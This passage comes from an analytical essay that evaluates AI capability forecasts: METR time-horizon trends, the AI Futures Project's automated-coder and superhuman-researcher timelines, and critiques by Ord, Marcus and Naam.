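Forecasters also seem to have expected similar progress on every test. The average pace was easier to predict than which test would improve most. On the logistic scale behind capability indices, which makes gains on different tests comparable, the median forecasts for the four tests in the table scored in percentages imply gains of 0.7 to 1.5 units. The actual gains ranged from 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified to 2.1 on Cybench and OSWorld.

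Several forecasts started from outdated or mistaken estimates of the present. The survey gave respondents a revenue total that used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling it would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion instead of $16 billion, still well short of the outcome. The survey also showed some respondents 55% as the current SWE-bench score before the organisers updated it to 71.7%. *AI 2027*, by its own later assessment, overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which made its forecast for the end of the year too high.

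Such errors matter more for current forecasts because the most important quantities are now speed-ups inside companies, which are much harder to measure than test scores.

### Week-long tasks in 2027

Anthropic said in June 2026 that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The forecast extrapolates from METR's time horizon, which Anthropic says doubles about every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would grow to about 75 hours, or two working weeks, at the start of 2027 and about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, at the end.

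A steady doubling may not be the right curve. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. This is a better test than choosing the curve that looks best, but the results being predicted had already happened.

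The most important assumption is that success on tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks will carry over to week-long projects in a company. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how much the type of task matters. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs few new ideas. It predicts a 90% success rate only for tasks that would take a person hours or days.

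Cotra suggests that longer projects might not be much harder, because a month-long project usually splits into smaller jobs, while debugging a single test is difficult to divide among several people. If some AI agents could divide up the work and others could do the pieces, a system able to handle 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on large projects rely on a shared understanding that written tickets don't capture.

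### An automated coder

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its preferred method extends the coding speed-up that AI gives engineers. In the simplest version, the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

$$u(t)=1+(u_0-1)\,2^{t/T}$$

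Here $u_0$ is the current speed-up, $T$ is the doubling time and $t$ is the time from now. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and leads to May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's trial results, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value, the same formula gives spring 2030. Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

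Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to infer from this increase that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

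AI Futures Project also extended the trends in AI company revenue and METR's time horizon, and all three methods gave similar dates. This is only modest confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that matched their views. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

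In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. This means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Since AI research involves a lot of programming, the forecast also implies an automated coder by then. Lifland's median for the AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

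METR's November report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

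Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, Lifland and colleagues' own model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November 2026. To update the forecast, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for the AI researcher in those was February 2027. That date therefore comes from a small and unusual subset of simulations, produced by a model that had just failed to predict a major development, and they had reached no firm conclusion about why it failed. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

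The forecast therefore depends most on METR being right that AI caused the acceleration, and on that effect continuing to grow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6.

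Other forecasters updated less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's result did not surprise thezvi, because the companies had been describing something similar for months. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not by much.

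### AI-discovered advances in pre-training

Jakub Pachocki thinks AI systems could conceivably produce a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. He bases this on the sudden run of mathematical results from OpenAI's recent models. He argues that pre-training research may also contain simple ideas that people have missed for years. He presents the burst only as a possibility, so he would not be wrong if it didn't happen in 2027.

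OpenAI's essay acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. This is the weakest point in the comparison, because a proof can be checked without training a new model, but an idea for pre-training may work in a small model and fail in a large one. If testing is the bottleneck, a system could produce hundreds of good proposals without much immediate effect on the next model.

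### Ord, Marcus and Naam

Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. He extrapolates from the rising cost of each gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and his most important assumption is that no cheaper source of progress will take over. METR reports that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, which challenges that assumption. If AI-assisted research is finding cheaper methods quickly enough, the costs Ord describes could keep rising without slowing progress. But METR studied one company over about a year, and Ord's forecast concerns the years after that.

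Marcus criticizes METR's chart but does not offer a rival curve. His most important objection for forecasts about software is that the chart uses a 50% success threshold. In METR's simple fitted curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so if horizons double every four months, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about eight months after reaching 50%. Redwood Research forecasts a far larger gap, with horizons of years at 50% success but hours or days at 90%. In that case, companies that need reliable code would have to wait much longer or keep checking the work.

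The most direct challenge to forecasts based on time horizons is Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

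Naam's argument depends on these records being a fair measure of what the models can do. Employees choose which tasks to give the models, and if they hand over harder and vaguer work as the models improve, the measured task length could stay flat while ability rises. Four months is also a short period, in which METR's trend would predict only about one doubling. Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not published comparable data, so Naam could not test his conclusion there.
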